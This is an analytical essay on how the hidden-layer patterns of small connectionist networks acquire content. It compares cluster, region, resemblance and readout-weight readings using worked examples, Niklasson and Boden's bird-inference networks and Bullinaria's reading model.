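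The argument for treating clusters as representations rests on how networks handle new inputs. Although the network has never received a new input's code, the input's hidden pattern often falls into an existing cluster, and the network often gets the answer right. Shea thinks this would be mysterious unless the new input shared some relevant property with the old ones. An untrained network has no such success to explain, so he assigns it no content. By contrast, someone who reads each unit as a feature could label even a unit with random weights, since some inputs will always activate it more than others.

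Shea's theory handles the small face networks well. Two networks can each have a cluster for the same person wherever their other clusters lie, because on his view the relations between clusters are not part of their content. He therefore regards a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as stronger evidence than is needed to show that two networks share content.

Borderline patterns are harder for Shea's theory to handle. In the earlier clustering example, a tiny change in pattern E moved it from the vowel cluster to the consonant cluster. For an analyst, this is a problem with the method, but on Shea's theory the choice of clustering method could determine what E represents. Shea accepts that some clusters have vague boundaries. Townsend adds that real patterns often crowd into the corners and edges of activation space, without the clear gaps that diagrams of clusters tend to show.

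Shea also has to exclude artificial properties. All the inputs in a cluster of red samples are also "red or blue or green or yellow", and he doesn't want the cluster to represent that. He allows only properties that could figure in natural laws, and leaves other philosophers to say which properties those are. The theory also doesn't explain where content first comes from, because the hidden clusters get their content from the outputs, and the builder of the network decides what the outputs mean.

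### Regions and resemblance

Feraz Azhar proposed in 2016 that content belongs to the regions into which the output units' decision boundaries divide activation space. These regions, which he calls polytopes, have flat sides and exact edges, so no one has to decide how close is close enough. A region represents the class of input with which it shares the most information, according to this measure:

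p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the probability that an input belongs to class x, p(y) the probability that its pattern falls in region y, and p(x, y) the probability of both. Suppose there are five inputs from each of two classes. The patterns for all five class 1 inputs and one class 2 input fall in the first region, and the other four fall in the second. For the first region, the measure is 0.37 for class 1 and −0.16 for class 2, so the region represents class 1 and the class 2 input there counts as an error.

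Townsend notes that a cluster of correctly classified patterns must lie inside one of these regions and may fill only a small part of it. He also objects to both theories on the grounds that networks transform individual patterns, not clusters or regions. Shea and Azhar could reply that every pattern in a group has the group's content, but then patterns within the group cannot differ in content.

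Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that individual hidden patterns get their content through structural resemblance. The patterns represent a domain when relations among them match relations among the things in it. On a weather map, for example, closely spaced lines represent a steep change in air pressure. Ink and air have little in common physically, but relations between the lines match relations between pressures. O'Brien and Opie's view is close to Churchland's, but it also requires the arrangement of patterns to match something outside the network.

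To test this, Townsend trained 660 networks to classify Munsell chips, some by hue, some by lightness and some by saturation. He then compared the distances between prototypes with the Munsell system's arrangement, which he took to be a circle of equally spaced hues and a straight line each for lightness and saturation. These are his averages for the same 627 chips that Laakso and Cottrell used.

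| Task | All hidden patterns, between networks | Hidden prototypes, between networks | Hidden prototypes with the Munsell arrangement | Hidden prototypes with averaged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hues | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Eight lightness values | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Seven saturation values | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The networks placed orange-like reds near yellow, although their training only required them to keep the categories apart. Townsend concludes that the results support structural resemblance and contradict Shea's claim that relations between clusters don't matter.

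The first conclusion is reasonable for colour, with some reservations. Averaging the input spectra by category already produces much of the same arrangement (last column). A natural check would be to measure how well those averages alone match the Munsell arrangement. The hue result also rests on only ten distances between five prototypes, and if the prototypes are evenly spaced around a circle, those distances take only two values.

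The second conclusion is too strong. Shea can accept that the relations exist and still deny that they are content, because the output units need only the categories. Townsend himself describes the extra structure as "unexploited" content, information that the network carries but does not use. His small face networks classified faces accurately even though they had almost none of that structure.

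### When a pattern's role changes

A word's hidden pattern can change with the surrounding input. In Elman's network, *boy* usually produced a different pattern at the start of a sentence than at the end. Churchland, and O'Brien and Opie, can treat this as a small difference in content. For Shea, the content differs only if the two patterns fall into separate clusters, which depends on how finely the analyst groups the patterns. For Azhar, it differs only if a decision boundary runs between them.

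Training context has a large effect on position. When Townsend compared networks that had learned hue with networks that had learned lightness from the same 627 chips, the correlation between their distances was only 0.17. Theories based on relative position can account for this, but they may make content too sensitive to context. If a pattern's content depends on all the other points that have content, adding a new colour to the training set could change what the pattern for red represents even if that pattern never moved. Townsend's comparison of five hues with ten suggests that this change would be small for colours.

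The theories differ most over how later units use the patterns. A layer with two hidden units might produce four patterns for colour chips: light red (0.9, 0.9), dark red (0.9, 0.1), light blue (0.1, 0.9) and dark blue (0.1, 0.1). One later unit has weights of 10 and 0 and a bias of −5, and turns on for red. Another has weights of 0 and 10 and the same bias, and turns on for light colours. The pattern (0.9, 0.1) turns the first unit on because the chip is red, and leaves the second off because the chip is dark.

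Churchland, and O'Brien and Opie, can say that the pattern represents dark red throughout, and that each later unit uses part of this content. This is sensible, but the distances do not show which part each unit uses, since they would be the same if one of the later units were missing.

Shea's rule gives the same content, dark red, as long as both later units are present. If only the unit for red remains, lightness is no longer relevant to the output. The two red clusters then have the same relevant property, but his rule requires different clusters to have different contents. As a refinement, he suggests redrawing the clusters according to how much a small change in a pattern alters the next layer's response. This would merge the two red clusters, but it would also make the later weights part of what defines a cluster.

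Azhar's theory includes those weights from the start. The pattern falls in the first unit's region for red and the second unit's region for dark, so it can have a different content for each unit. The drawback is that content can change while the hidden layer stays the same. Hinton and colleagues imagined a network learning that chimpanzees like onions by changing only its outgoing weights. The hidden patterns and the distances between them all stayed fixed, but the decision boundaries could move.

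## The argument that neither reading captures context

Azhar's theory allows a pattern's content to change when only the outgoing weights change. If he is right, nobody can work out what a pattern represents from the hidden layer alone, whether they list the constituents of the input or measure distances between patterns. Niklasson and Boden supply most of a more general argument for this conclusion:

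1. A network's training set is the only context it receives, and any content in its hidden patterns depends on that context.
2. The arrangement of the patterns in activation space depends on the relations that the training set expresses.
3. The weights that receive a pattern extract its content, so those weights and the receiving units can define what the content is.
4. Neither a list of the input's constituents nor a table of distances between patterns includes those weights.
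5. So neither reading captures a pattern's content in context.

Niklasson and Boden make the claims in steps 1 to 3. Steps 4 and 5 go beyond what they claim, because they were arguing against the classical theory that Fodor and Pylyshyn defend, not against cluster analysis. They even labelled their network's outputs by the nearest stored pattern, though they conceded that this could be "somewhat misleading".

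Niklasson and Boden emphasise the training set partly because they want a fair comparison. Someone who offers "John loves Mary" as an example can rely on everything that English speakers know about people and love, whereas a network has only its training examples. They argue that both sides should be allowed the same assumptions about context, so they avoided natural language and used small sets of facts in which birds fly and penguins don't.

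Boden and Niklasson (2000), in *Semantic systematicity and context in connectionist networks*, argue that networks can achieve "context-dependent systematicity". They use extra feedback during learning to make the representations depend on context. They therefore hold that training puts context into the patterns and the receiving weights extract it.

### Information that an operation can obtain

Niklasson and Boden defend the claim that weights extract content by quoting a principle from the psychologist Stephen Palmer. In *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1978), Palmer holds that the only information in a representation is "that for which operations are defined to obtain it". For example, a printed phone book lists people by name. Under Palmer's principle, it also contains the answer to "Whose number is this?" only if reading the whole book line by line counts as one of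 the operations.

Hidden patterns raise the same problem. If an analyst's operations count, a pattern contains everything that any decoder, probe or distance measure can extract from it, and Palmer's principle is no objection to either reading. Niklasson and Boden need a narrower version of the principle, in which only the network's own operations count. But then deleting a layer's outgoing weights would remove all the information from its patterns, even though the patterns would stay the same and a probe could still separate them. That is an odd use of the word "information". It seems better to say that a pattern carries whatever a decoder could recover, and that the network uses only what its weights respond to. The argument is then about the content the network uses.

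Herbert Simon calls two representations computationally equivalent if the same amount of computation extracts the same information from each. This is a finer test than whether the information is present. A phone book sorted by number has the same entries as one sorted by name, but it is far more useful for identifying a caller. Likewise, a later unit can extract some information from a hidden pattern with a single weighted sum, while other information would take another hidden layer to extract.

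Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complains that connectionists rarely say when a network misrepresents something. Niklasson and Boden's view allows for error, even though it takes a pattern's content to depend on how the next unit uses it, because that content may not fit the input. If a penguin produces a pattern that later units classify as flying, the pattern's content is that the animal flies, which is false.

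Stich also asks the harder question of when, during training, a pattern starts to represent anything. The weights change gradually, so content defined by the weights presumably does too, whereas a symbol in a language of thought either represents something or doesn't.

The claims about training support less of the conclusion than they seem to. The weights of the two-unit network that detects equal inputs can be chosen by hand, without a training set, and its hidden patterns then have the same effects as if training had produced those weights. A finished network's training set therefore affects what the network does only through its weights. The training set still matters for naming the content, because the training examples, or the people who coded them, determine whether an output near 1 means "bird" or "vowel", and the weights alone do not show this.

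The training set also does not determine the arrangement of patterns by itself. Chan (1991) found that a network's internal code depends on how the training patterns are encoded, how similar they are, and how the network is structured. The network's structure is not part of the training set, though the encoding and the similarities arguably are. Townsend's small face networks, which differed in size, arranged the same people in unrelated ways.

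### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

The best-known argument that context alters a pattern's constituents began in a debate at a Cognitive Science Society meeting in 1984, when Pylyshyn suggested that the connectionist representation of coffee is the representation of a cup with coffee minus the representation of a cup without coffee.

Smolensky applies this to an imagined network whose units stand for features. For a cup with coffee, the active units include brown liquid with a flat top surface, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid contacting porcelain, hot liquid, burnt odour, and upright container with a handle. Subtracting the cup without coffee removes the container and leaves the other five, which Smolensky says represent coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee would leave a quite different pattern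 each time.

Smolensky points out that the pattern for a cup with coffee divides only approximately into coffee and cup, since brown liquid contacting porcelain belongs to neither alone. He calls the part that corresponds to coffee a context-dependent constituent because its make-up depends on the whole it belongs to. The context of the word *coffee* in a sentence is the other words around it, but in Smolensky's network the context is inside the coffee pattern itself, in the activities of its units.

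In some distributed schemes, constituents do not depend on context. In Smolensky's own tensor product scheme with numbered positions, an *a* in first position adds the same numbers whatever letter comes next. If its role depends instead on its neighbours, what it adds changes with them. Smolensky's coffee example shows how constituents could depend on context, but he made up its features rather than finding them in a trained network.

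In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) reject Smolensky's approach. They argue that the constituents of a classical representation have causal effects, and that his complex patterns have no such constituents. The phrases "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee" contain the same word *coffee*, so a rule that applies to the word can operate on both. If the coffee pattern differs for each container, the two representations share no part for a rule to operate on. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that connectionists can't use constituents to explain systematicity.

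They are right that Smolensky's coffee pattern is not a constituent in the classical sense. It is also the analyst who subtracts one pattern from another, and the network may contain nothing that performs the subtraction. The causal objection is weaker. Smolensky answers that the coffee patterns have features in common, and that these features directly produce the effects the patterns share. A later unit with a large weight from the burnt odour feature would respond to coffee in any context where that feature is active.

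But the patterns may have less in common than this answer requires. Smolensky lists features only for the cup, so the values below are guesses for four crude features.

| | Brown liquid | Burnt odour | Roasted grounds | Ripe cherries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in a cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee in a can | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee on a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt toast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

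No feature is common to all three coffee patterns, but a later unit with weights of 10, 0, 10 and 10 and a bias of −5 turns on for each of them and stays off for burnt toast. In this network, the three patterns are united by the later unit's identical response to them. Fodor and McLaughlin could fairly object that nothing guarantees that a network will have such a unit, so systematicity remains unexplained. Still, the example supports Niklasson and Boden because it shows weights extracting content.

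Distance-based readings also do badly here. Coffee in a cup is 1.41 from coffee in a can but only 1 from burnt toast, its nearest neighbour in the table.

### Close patterns on opposite sides of a boundary

The same thing can happen with only two hidden values, x and y. Niklasson and Boden's example of a receiving unit is

z = s(−3.7x + 9.4y − 3.2)

Add a second unit that receives the same two values:

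t = s(9.4x − 3.7y − 3.2)

The three patterns below, the t unit, and the recoding discussed later are this report's own.

| Pattern | Values (x, y) | Output of z | Output of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1, 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.1, 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| R | 0.9, 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the z unit puts P and R in one class and Q in the other. Yet P is closer to Q, at a distance of 0.15, than to R, at 0.87. Cosine similarity gives the same ordering, with 0.99 for P and Q and 0.81 for P and R. Labelling P by its nearest neighbour would therefore give it the wrong class.

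The short move from Q to P goes almost directly across the boundary and raises the z unit's total input by 1.41. The much longer move from P to R raises it by only 0.33, because it runs nearly parallel to the boundary. The increase in x lowers the total by 2.96, and the increase in y raises it by 3.29.

For the t unit, P and Q belong together and R is the exception, which matches the distances. The distance-based reading is therefore right about one unit and wrong about the other, and we can't tell from the distances which unit it is right about.

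Two patterns that are close enough together must produce similar outputs. The z unit's weight vector has a length of √(3.7² + 9.4²), or about 10.1, so a move of length d can change the unit's total input by at most 10.1d. The slope of the logistic function is never more than a quarter, so the output can change by at most about 2.5d. Two patterns 0.01 apart therefore can't differ in output by more than about 0.025. But working out how close the patterns must be requires the weights.

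An invented example can only show that such cases are possible. Bullinaria, in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, found similar cases in a trained network, a modified NETtalk with 300 hidden units. The network learned to pronounce all 2,998 one-syllable words in its training set and correctly pronounced 98.8% of a set of 166 non-words.

Bullinaria first clustered the average patterns for 65 letter-sound pairings. The tree looked sensible, with vowels, consonants and silent letters in separate groups. Then he clustered individual words. *Pint* grouped with *tint*, and *give* with *gibe*, although the vowels in each pair sound different. Some larger groups, such as words in which *ind* has a long *i*, also seemed to be in the wrong main cluster. Yet the network pronounced all of these words correctly, because its output units separated patterns that the cluster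 analysis had put together.

Bullinaria's explanation is that the network does not use Euclidean distance, or any other distance, between hidden patterns. He also noticed that the distances for individual words barely differed, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and he doubted that clustering made much sense in such a space. Some of the odd groupings may therefore have been fragile. Still, *pint* and *tint* differ by one letter, so it is plausible that their patterns really were close and that the output weights were sensitive to the small difference.

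### Changing the distances without changing the outputs

It is also possible to change which patterns are neighbours and leave every output as it was. Suppose a recoding replaces each pattern's x and y with two new values:

u = −3.7x + 9.4y

v = 0.1x

P becomes (3.86, 0.01), Q becomes (2.45, 0.01) and R becomes (4.19, 0.09). P is now 0.34 from R and 1.41 from Q, so its nearest neighbour has changed from Q to R. The recoding loses no information, because x is 10v and y is (u + 37v) / 9.4. The later units only need new weights:

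z = s(u − 3.2)

t = s(−0.394u + 79.4v − 3.2)

Apart from rounding, both units now give the same outputs as before for P, Q, R and every other pattern.

The same trick works in a layer of any size. Let M be a table of numbers that recodes each hidden pattern h as Mh, and suppose another table, M⁻¹, undoes it. If V contains the original readout weights, the new weights are VM⁻¹, and

(VM⁻¹)(Mh) = Vh

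The later units receive the same totals however M changes the distances. Only special recodings, such as rotations, preserve all the distances. By Simon's test, the two versions of the layer are equivalent, because each later unit still computes one weighted sum of the same number of values.

If the hidden units are linear, their incoming weights can include the recoding. Two networks could then give the same output for every input but have different nearest neighbours in their hidden layers. Logistic hidden units can't take a value like 3.86, so a logistic network would need an extra linear layer.

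Cryptographers use a far more extreme version of this idea, called homomorphic encryption. It scrambles numbers in a way that still lets a computer do arithmetic on them, even though only someone with the key can read the result and the distances between scrambled values reveal nothing useful about the originals.

Recoding is a serious problem for Churchland's theory, because it would change the content of P without changing anything the later units do. If he chose the right measure of distance by appealing to how the network uses its patterns, he would be bringing in the readout weights.

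It is less of a problem for an analyst who only uses distances as evidence, because training is more likely to produce some recodings than others. The recoded t unit needs a weight of 79.4, more than eight times as large as any of the original weights. Training usually starts from small weights and often penalises large ones, so it is unlikely to produce this recoding. Distances can therefore be good evidence about networks trained in the usual way, but how good they are has to be tested, and Bullinaria's network is a reason for caution.

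The constituent reading still holds after recoding, because the same inputs produce the recoded patterns and a decoder can undo the recoding before it recovers the constituents.

### How the argument fares for each kind of context

The claim that neither reading captures context is mostly false if context means the surrounding input. Distances between token patterns reflect that input. Elman found, for example, that *boy* at the start of a sentence was on a different branch from *boy* at the end. A constituent reading can also include the surrounding input by counting earlier words as constituents and checking whether a decoder can recover them.

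A list of constituents leaves out how they combine. In the toy language whose only words are *wig* and *leg*, the constituents of *lig* are *l*, *i* and *g*. The list is complete, but it does not show that *g* completes a word after *wi* but not after *li*.

The argument is also weak on training context, at least as an objection to distance-based readings. Training changes both the hidden patterns and the weights that receive them, so the distances between patterns tend to match the task. Wiles and Ollila observe that regions of hidden space correspond to classes of equivalent outputs. The low correlation between Townsend's hue and lightness networks also suggests that distances depend partly on what a network has learned to do.

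The three-point example therefore seems less of a problem. P and Q have intermediate outputs, so if their targets are 1 and 0, training is incomplete. Further training would tend to push P up and to the left and Q down and to the right, away from each other across the boundary. For the z unit to output 0.9 for one pattern and 0.1 for the other, the two must be at least 0.43 apart.

But that minimum depends on the weights. If training doubles them, the patterns need to be only half as far apart, so training can reduce the errors without separating P and Q much. A network can end up with correct outputs but misleading neighbours, as Bullinaria's apparently did.

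Constituent readings capture training context less well. Suppose two networks can both encode "Tweety is a penguin", but one has learned that penguins fly and the other that they don't. Decoding gives the same constituents for both, Tweety and penguin. In Niklasson and Boden's design, what the network learns about flying also changes how it encodes penguins, so the two patterns could differ in a way that matters for flying. One could reasonably say that the patterns have the same content and the networks merely have different beliefs about penguins, since people with false beliefs about penguins can still think about them. But the constituent reading would then ignore some of the information that the pattern carries.

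The argument succeeds on downstream use, because neither reading shows how later units respond to a pattern. A decoder can recover constituents that no later unit responds to. Distances give equal weight to every direction in activation space, while later units may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. Neither reading would reveal a fact that a network had learned through its outgoing weights alone, such as the one about chimpanzees and onions.

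### A distance based on the readout weights

A defender of distance-based readings can respond by changing the measure. Given two hidden patterns g and h and a table V of readout weights, one can define their distance as

d(g, h) = ‖V(g − h)‖

This is the ordinary distance between the totals that the two patterns send to the later units. Even a large difference in the hidden layer adds nothing to this distance if no later unit responds to it, while a small one adds a lot if the weights magnify it. Recoding the layer and adjusting the weights to match leaves the distance unchanged.

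| Measure | P to Q | P to R | Nearest to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance, original values | 0.15 | 0.87 | Q |
| Ordinary distance, recoded values | 1.41 | 0.34 | R |
| Readout distance, z unit only | 1.41 | 0.33 | R |
| Readout distance, t unit only | 0.56 | 6.23 | Q |
| Readout distance, both units | 1.52 | 6.23 | Q |

This is a good reply, since it shows that nothing is wrong with distances as such. But anyone who makes it also accepts the main point of the argument, because the measure now contains the weights that the original distances left out. They must also still choose which units to include. With both units included, P's nearest neighbour is Q again, which is misleading for anyone who wants to know what the z unit will do.

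Another complication is that the measure compares total inputs rather than outputs. Totals of 5 and 10 are far apart, but a logistic unit turns them into outputs of 0.993 and almost exactly 1. An analyst who cares about outputs should compare those instead.

Bullinaria recommends reading hidden patterns through the output weights, partly because the alternatives worked badly. Using 14,766 words and non-words, he found a direction of his own that correctly separated every item with a long *i* from those with a short one. But the items near the dividing point were not the ones for which the network's output was borderline, so his direction was not the one the network used. The output weights avoid this problem in a network with one hidden layer, because each output unit's weighted sum of hidden activations, with its threshold, is its output before the logistic function is applied.

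In a deeper network, the units that receive a pattern are often hidden units too, so their activity also needs interpreting. The builder has usually fixed the meaning of the output units, but we may have to trace the weights through many layers to reach them. Weights are also hard to interpret. Shultz and Elman remark that diagrams of learned weights tend to show mainly how complex the weights are and how much they vary between networks that have learned the same problem.

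Only a narrower version of the claim in step 5 holds up. Neither the constituents of an input nor the ordinary distances between patterns determine which information in a pattern later units use, or how they use it. Whether this matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. The output weights, not the nearest neighbour, are the right guide to how Bullinaria's network will pronounce *pint*. They matter less for finding out whether the same hidden layer could support a new task, because that task would have its own weights.

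## Reading content through the weights that use a pattern

Niklasson and Boden used three small networks that reason about birds to illustrate their claim that the receiving weights extract a pattern's content. They could draw every decision boundary in these networks, so they could follow a pattern from one network into the next and work out what would happen to it.

### Birds, penguins and Tweety

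The object encoder is a RAAM that compresses an object's name and the pattern for its class into a single pattern. It forms Bird from *bird* and an empty slot, Penguin from *penguin* and Bird, and Tweety from *tweety* and Penguin. On another branch, it forms Sparrow from *sparrow* and Bird, and Ernie from *ernie* and Sparrow.

The assertion encoder, also a RAAM, combines an object's pattern with Fly and then combines the result with Can or Cannot. The inference network receives a pattern such as (Penguin Fly) and has to turn it into the pattern for ((Penguin Fly) Cannot). It learned that birds can fly, that sparrows can fly and that penguins can't. Niklasson and Boden then tested it on Ernie and Tweety. The assertion encoder had learned both possible conclusions for each, so its training did not favour either answer.

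Unusually, errors pass between the networks during training. Suppose the inference network receives (Penguin Fly) and its output is too close to the pattern for Can. The error changes the inference network's weights. It also passes back to the assertion encoder, changing how that encoder forms (Penguin Fly), and from there to the object encoder, changing the pattern for Penguin. Penguin's pattern therefore comes to reflect the inferences involving penguins, as well as their name and class. Niklasson and Boden call this contextual feedback.

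An earlier system by Niklasson and van Gelder used a separate network to give similar patterns to items of similar types. Robert Hadley had questioned many connectionist claims of systematicity. He was concerned about this step and classed the result as a borderline case. With contextual feedback, the similarities come from errors on the task itself.

In the bird example, each encoder had only two hidden units, so its patterns are points in a square. Bird's pattern settled near (0, 1). When the object encoder decodes Sparrow or Penguin, its two output units for the class have to reproduce that pattern, with the first unit off and the second on. Every direct member of Bird must therefore lie on the "off" side of the first unit's boundary and the "on" side of the second's. For members of Penguin, the same units have to reproduce Penguin's pattern instead, which puts those members in the top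 right of the square, where both values are above 0.5.

When the assertion encoder combines a pattern from that corner with Fly, the result falls in a predictable part of the encoder's own square. The inference network maps most of that part to an area where both values again exceed 0.5, and the assertion encoder's output units classify all of that area as Cannot. So the system concludes that Tweety can't fly, although nobody trained it on that inference.

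The same analysis shows where the system will fail. If the assertion about a new penguin has a pattern of about (1.0, 0.3), the inference network will move that pattern to the wrong side of a boundary, and the system will output that the penguin flies. Niklasson and Boden could work this out from the weights without testing the system on such a penguin.

### How secure are the simulation results?

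For a larger test, Niklasson and Boden used two abstract taxonomies, D1 and D2. Each test object could inherit a positive or a negative answer, depending on the chain of classes followed. In D2, A5 leads to the negative answer in two steps and to the positive one in three. B5 leads to either answer in two steps. C1 resembles Richard Nixon in an extended version of a well-known puzzle. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican and a colonel, both of which suggest he wasn't.

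They trained the system 30 times on each taxonomy with contextual feedback and 30 times without it, using three hidden units in each encoder. They scored each answer by whether the inference network's output was closer to the assertion encoder's pattern for the positive conclusion or for the negative one. In the first run on D1, the output for A5 was 1.300 from the positive pattern and 0.116 from the negative one, so the answer was negative. This was a clear case, since two points in a unit cube can be at most 1.73 apart.

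The first two columns of figures give the shares of positive answers that Niklasson and Boden report. The standard errors are calculated from those shares and the number of runs.

| Taxonomy and object | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, A5 | 30% | 37% | −7 | 12 |
| D1, B5 | 77% | 62% | +15 | 12 |
| D2, A5 | 10% | 20% | −10 | 9 |
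| D2, B5 | 43% | 13% | +30 | 11 |
| D2, C1 | 20% | 47% | −27 | 12 |

If the two shares are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of their difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30 ]

For C1 this is √(0.0053 + 0.0083), or about 0.12. (No whole number of runs out of 30 gives 62%. It would fit 18 out of 29, so one run may be missing, but this hardly changes the standard error.)

Chance alone often produces a difference of one standard error, but it produces one of more than two only about 5% of the time. Three of the five differences could easily be noise. The rise for B5 in D2, from 4 positive runs to 13, is 2.7 standard errors, and the fall for C1, from 14 to 6, is 2.3. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a probability of about 0.02 for a difference as large as B5's if feedback has no effect, and about 0.05 for C1's. With five comparisons, a strict correction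 would require a probability of 0.01 or less, and neither difference meets that threshold. The effect on B5 is probably real, and the effect on C1 may be.

Both changes make sense. B5 has equally long routes to the two answers, and with feedback the answers split almost evenly. C1 has more classes on the negative side, and with feedback most of its answers are negative. But Niklasson and Boden's claim that feedback also increased the preference for the shorter route for A5 in D2 rests on a difference of three runs. The preference itself is secure, since A5 came out negative in 27 of 30 runs with feedback and 24 of 30 without.

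All 30 networks with feedback had the same training set, yet 13 gave the positive answer for B5 and 17 the negative one, presumably because they started from different weights. The training set therefore didn't determine which answer B5's pattern would produce, and an analyst would need to examine each network's weights to find out. This fits Niklasson and Boden's claim that weights extract content better than their claim that content depends on the training set.

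Scoring the answers by distance is also a little odd, because the assertion encoder already had output units that could separate Can from Cannot in the bird example, and its counterparts in D1 and D2 could presumably have done the scoring. Niklasson and Boden reply that the nearest-pattern rule favours neither answer, so the average over many runs is fair. That protects the percentages from a consistent bias, but individual runs near a boundary could still be mislabelled.

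### The output weights of a reading network

Bullinaria's reading network allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Clustering grouped *pint* with *tint*, although the network pronounced both correctly. *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* reports that exception words still fell into the wrong clusters with only 30 hidden units, so the large size of the original layer, which had 300, was not the only problem.

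He also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which patterns vary most. The first two components separated the average patterns for vowels, consonants and silent letters. But for individual words, many exceptions were again in the wrong group. The first three components accounted for only 24% of the variation, and the method ignores the output weights, which determine which variation affects the output.

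Discriminant analysis looks for the direction that best separates two groups chosen by the analyst, but it can separate them even when the groups are random. Bullinaria used it on the long *i* of *pint* and the short *i* of *hit*. His score was the share of the variation along the direction that lay between the two groups, so 1 would mean that there was no variation within either group. With 160 examples, the score was 1.0000 both for the two vowels and for the same examples assigned to two groups at random.

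With all 511 training examples, the real groups scored 0.98 and the random ones 0.61, but the direction for the real groups still misclassified new words and non-words that the network itself handled properly. After further adjustment, a similar procedure even found a direction that separated the training examples into random groups. This is not very surprising, because a flat boundary can usually divide random points in any way if there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. The limit is about 600 points for 300 hidden units but only about 60 for 30 units, and with 30 units Bullinaria could no longer separate the random groups.

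The output weights define the directions in hidden-unit space that the network itself uses. Bullinaria plotted each word by its total input to the short-*i* unit and its total input to the long-*i* unit. Every word had a positive total for its own sound and a negative total for the other. *Pint*, *hive* and *wind* were on the correct side but close to the border.

The total is the output before the logistic function, so it necessarily agrees with the output. But a word's distance from the border also predicts response times, which can't be predicted from its correct pronunciation alone. If activity builds up gradually at the output, words with smaller totals should take longer to reach a response. The totals were smallest for rare exception words, and Bullinaria reports that the resulting predictions broadly agree with experiments on how quickly people name written words.

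Damage provides a stronger test. Bullinaria multiplied all the weights and thresholds by a number between 0 and 1, making it smaller and smaller. This pushes every hidden activity towards 0.5, so the total for output unit j heads towards

Aⱼ = ½ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ − θⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden unit i and θⱼ is the threshold. These end points averaged about −50, so all the words drifted in roughly the same direction on the plot, and those that had started nearest the border crossed it first. Most of the early errors were on rare exceptions, and small amounts of damage tended to make their pronunciation regular, as if *pint* rhymed with *tint*. People with surface dyslexia make errors of this kind.

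Bullinaria obtained similar results from four other kinds of damage, including adding noise to the weights and removing hidden units. But with a sixth kind, limiting how large any weight could be, words moved very unevenly, and the ones nearest the border were not reliably the first to cross. Distance from the border is therefore a good guide to which words are fragile only if the damage affects all of them in much the same way. None of the six kinds reproduced phonological dyslexia, in which people lose the ability to read non-words, and Bullinaria accepts that this is a limit of the model.

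### Multiplying activity by outgoing weight

The psychologist Dennis Sanger devised contribution analysis, which includes the output weights before any statistics are done. It multiplies each hidden unit's activity by the weight on its connection to an output unit. The product is the hidden unit's contribution, the amount by which it raises or lowers the output unit's total input.

Suppose two hidden units have outgoing weights of 0.5 and 10, and the output unit has a bias of −4.5. The network produces three hidden patterns, K, L and M.

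| Pattern | Activities | Contributions | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.45, 3 | −1.05 | 0.26 |
| L | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.05, 3 | −1.45 | 0.19 |
| M | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.45, 6 | 1.95 | 0.88 |

Measured by activity, K is closer to M (0.3 away) than to L (0.8 away). Measured by contribution, K is closer to L (0.4 away) than to M (3 away), so a cluster tree would group K with L, which has a similar output. The first hidden unit varies a lot but has little effect on the output, so multiplying by the weights reduces its influence on the distances.

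Contributions also show how much an output relies on one unit. Bullinaria divides a contribution by the total, and if this ratio is greater than 1, removing the contribution reverses the total's sign. For M, the second unit's ratio is 6/1.95, or about 3.1, so without that unit the total would be −4.05 and the output would fall to about 0.02. In a model he studied with Nick Chater, every input depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1 when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, and none did when it had more than 150.

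Two patterns can be far apart in their contributions even when those contributions add up to the same total. If one pattern's contributions are 3 and 0 and another's are 0 and 3, the output unit receives 3 from both, yet the contributions are 4.24 apart. Contribution analysis therefore retains differences in how the network produced its output, even when they don't affect the output unit.

Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, found several such differences. They studied networks in which the inputs also connect directly to the output units, so the hidden patterns only partly determine the output. One task was to decide whether exactly one of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, was high. The output had to distinguish only two cases, but in all three networks trained on this task, the contributions formed four clusters, one for each combination of high and low inputs. Other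 networks learned to add or multiply two numbers and compare the answer with a third. In these, the contributions helped to separate addition from multiplication, although the output indicated only whether the answer was greater than, less than or equal to the third number.

Sanger's full definition also reverses the sign of a contribution whenever the output ought to be low, so that a positive contribution always pushes towards the correct answer. The drawback is that the analysis can then put two inputs with opposite answers at the same point. Suppose one input has contributions of 2 and −1 and should turn the output on, while another has contributions of −2 and 1 and should turn it off. After the sign change, both have contributions of 2 and −1.

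Shultz and Elman ran into this problem with a network trained to classify points as belonging to one of two interlocking spirals. Every point has a mirror image on the other spiral, and the analysis made the two look alike. They suggest leaving out the sign change in such cases, since the network doesn't have access to the correct answer while it is processing an input. Without it, however, one can no longer see directly which contributions help and which hinder.

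### Overlapping regions

A cluster tree gives some similarities priority over others, because each pattern belongs to only one branch at any one level. A red circle can be grouped with other red things or with other circles, but not with both as separate branches at the same level. The output weights don't have this restriction, because one output unit can respond to red while another responds to circles.

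Wiles and Ollila, in *Intersecting regions*, looked for this kind of overlap in a network that reproduced simple scenes. Each scene had two locations, and each location was empty or held an object in one of three shapes and one of three colours. Each location therefore had ten possible states, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 scenes. The network had 12 input, 20 hidden and 12 output units.

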